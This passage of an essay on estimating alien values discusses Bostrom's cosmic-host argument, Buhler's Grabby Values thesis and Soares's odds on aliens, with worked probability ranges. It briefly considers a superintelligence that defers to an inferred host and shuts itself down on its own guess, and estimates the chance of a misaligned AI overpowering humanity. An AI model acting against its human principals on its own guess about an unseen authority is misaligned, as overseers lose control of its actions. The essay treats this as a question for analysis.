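If we give each step a probability between 50% and 90%, given that the earlier steps hold, the probability that all five hold is between 3% and 59%. Someone could therefore be fairly confident of each step and still have almost no idea how likely the conclusion is.

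The critique raises doubts about most of the steps. Octopuses are clever and have dexterous limbs, but they haven't developed anything like human technology, so alien intelligence may not resemble ours either. Coordination is difficult when messages take thousands of years to arrive and nobody can check what happens deep inside another civilization's territory. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it is domination rather than a norm. We might still have a prudential reason to obey such a rule, but the moral reason would be weaker. A superintelligence may not be able to tell by reasoning alone whether a host exists, because that could require evidence from space.

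Bostrom anticipates some of this. He suggests that advanced societies might converge once they can redesign themselves and consult AI advisers, and says the lack of convergence on Earth so far is not strong evidence against this. That is reasonable, but it doesn't provide positive support for the step.

Knowing that a host exists wouldn't tell us what it wants. The critique proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative civilizations might share, including honesty with oneself, impartiality, giving priority to reducing extreme suffering, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. The list is sensible, but it closely resembles what some human philosophers already believe, so it may be another case of social projection.

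Building an AI that defers to the host resembles ceding control in the worked decision, because both commit us to values nobody has observed. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted this. That limits how badly things could go for the host, but it might reassure humans less, especially if the AI had misjudged the host's wishes. It would be more cautious to build an AI that could learn about cosmic norms and cooperate with others, but would not give up human interests based on a guess.

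### Whether to study alien values now

Jim Buhler, who proposed the Grabby Values Selection Thesis, thinks people should study alien values now. If the models of expanding civilizations are right, our descendants will eventually meet aliens, and aliens will take over our part of the universe if we don't. Whether human extinction would be a loss for the universe then depends partly on what those aliens value. Someone who cares mainly about suffering would want to know whether the aliens care about it more than our own AI systems would. Buhler knew of nobody working on alien values, though he doesn't think they are harder to predict than how fast aliens spread, which researchers have already tried to model.

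A reader replied that the question has almost no practical importance unless we already live inside an alien sphere of influence. The reader thought any meeting would probably be between a superintelligence descended from humans and one descended from aliens, and that ours would be much better than we are at estimating alien values. The reader also recommended Robert Freitas's long 1970s study, *Xenology*, partly as a warning. Freitas thought there might be billions of intelligent species in our galaxy, while many of Buhler's readers expect a universe of rapidly expanding superintelligences. Neither view is based on observations of aliens, and today's may look as dated in fifty years as Freitas's does now.

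The reply works only for decisions that can wait until a superintelligence exists, such as how to negotiate with a neighbour. People have to make other decisions before then, including how much to spend on preventing extinction and how cooperative to make the first superintelligence.

How much research would help with these decisions depends on the numbers. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and that if humans died out, aliens would eventually use a share s of the region we would have used. If they would create a fraction v of the value that we would, extinction would cost:

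1 − s × v

If s is 0.5, learning that v is 0.9 instead of 0.1 reduces the loss from extinction from 0.95 to 0.55, so preventing extinction would still be very important. If s is 1, the same discovery reduces the loss from 0.9 to 0.1, which could change a person's priorities completely. Alien values therefore matter for this decision mainly if aliens would take over nearly everything we left behind, and we could first investigate whether they would.

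Another of Buhler's readers suggested avoiding the problem by acting as if we were the first civilization. No early civilization can rule out being first, and the one that is first needs to be careful about the AI it builds. Buhler thought this was a good point but wasn't sure that everyone should act this way, because civilizations that each assumed they were first might be badly prepared for conflict.

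### How to state an estimate

A weak estimate is more useful if other people can see what it depends on. Soares, for example, has published a set of odds about aliens and the future. He describes them as rough, unstable and off the cuff, but gives them anyway because they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

An estimate should state its premises. Soares gives 4 to 1 odds (80%) that aliens or their AI systems would eventually overpower humanity if humans could never build superintelligence. He splits the 80% into a 50% chance for evolved aliens and a 30% chance for a misaligned AI that aliens built. He bases this split on a guess that a third of advanced alien civilizations accidentally destroy themselves with AI, since a third of 80% is about 27%. He says he doesn't have much of an argument for that guess.

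An estimate should have a range, particularly where a guess has little support. If the share of civilizations that destroy themselves could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, the chance that a misaligned alien AI overpowers us is between 8% and 56%. The total chance of being overpowered, by evolved aliens or their AI, stays at 80%, so a reader who saw only that number would miss most of the uncertainty. The range matters to Soares, who expects a future under a misaligned AI to be much worse than one under evolved aliens.

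Soares also estimates whether advanced aliens are sentient. If his ideas about consciousness contain no huge mistakes, he gives odds of between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are sentient, which is a probability of 25% to 33%. But he thinks there is about a one-in-four chance of such a mistake, and in that case he doesn't know what to expect. If we allow any probability from 0 to 1 in that case, the lowest and highest overall figures are:

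0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 19%

0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 50%

The full estimate is therefore about 19% to 50%, a much wider range than the first pair of odds suggests. Soares says he has not laid out the ideas about consciousness behind the estimate, so readers can't check its most important premise.

Anyone giving an estimate should say what would change it. A well-tested theory of consciousness would change Soares's odds on sentience, but he warns that finding it easy to empathise with an alien should not, because people readily see minds in things that have none. He also thinks, though he is very unsure, that most aliens would not be glad to find us. To improve that estimate, he would want to know how often intelligent species evolve in conditions that encourage concern for outsiders. He suspects humans developed this concern because our ancestors depended on people beyond their own families,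 couldn't calculate exactly which favours would benefit them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to remove the excess kindness.

Someone facing the worked decision could likewise estimate that the probability that the agent shares our values is between 0.05 and 0.9, provided that its past behaviour is at least some guide to what it would do with more power. The best option changes at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.54. Evidence that moved the whole range below 0.54 would rule out ceding control under any of the three rules, and evidence that moved the whole range above 0.2 would rule out abstaining. Evidence that only narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.8 would leave all three options open.
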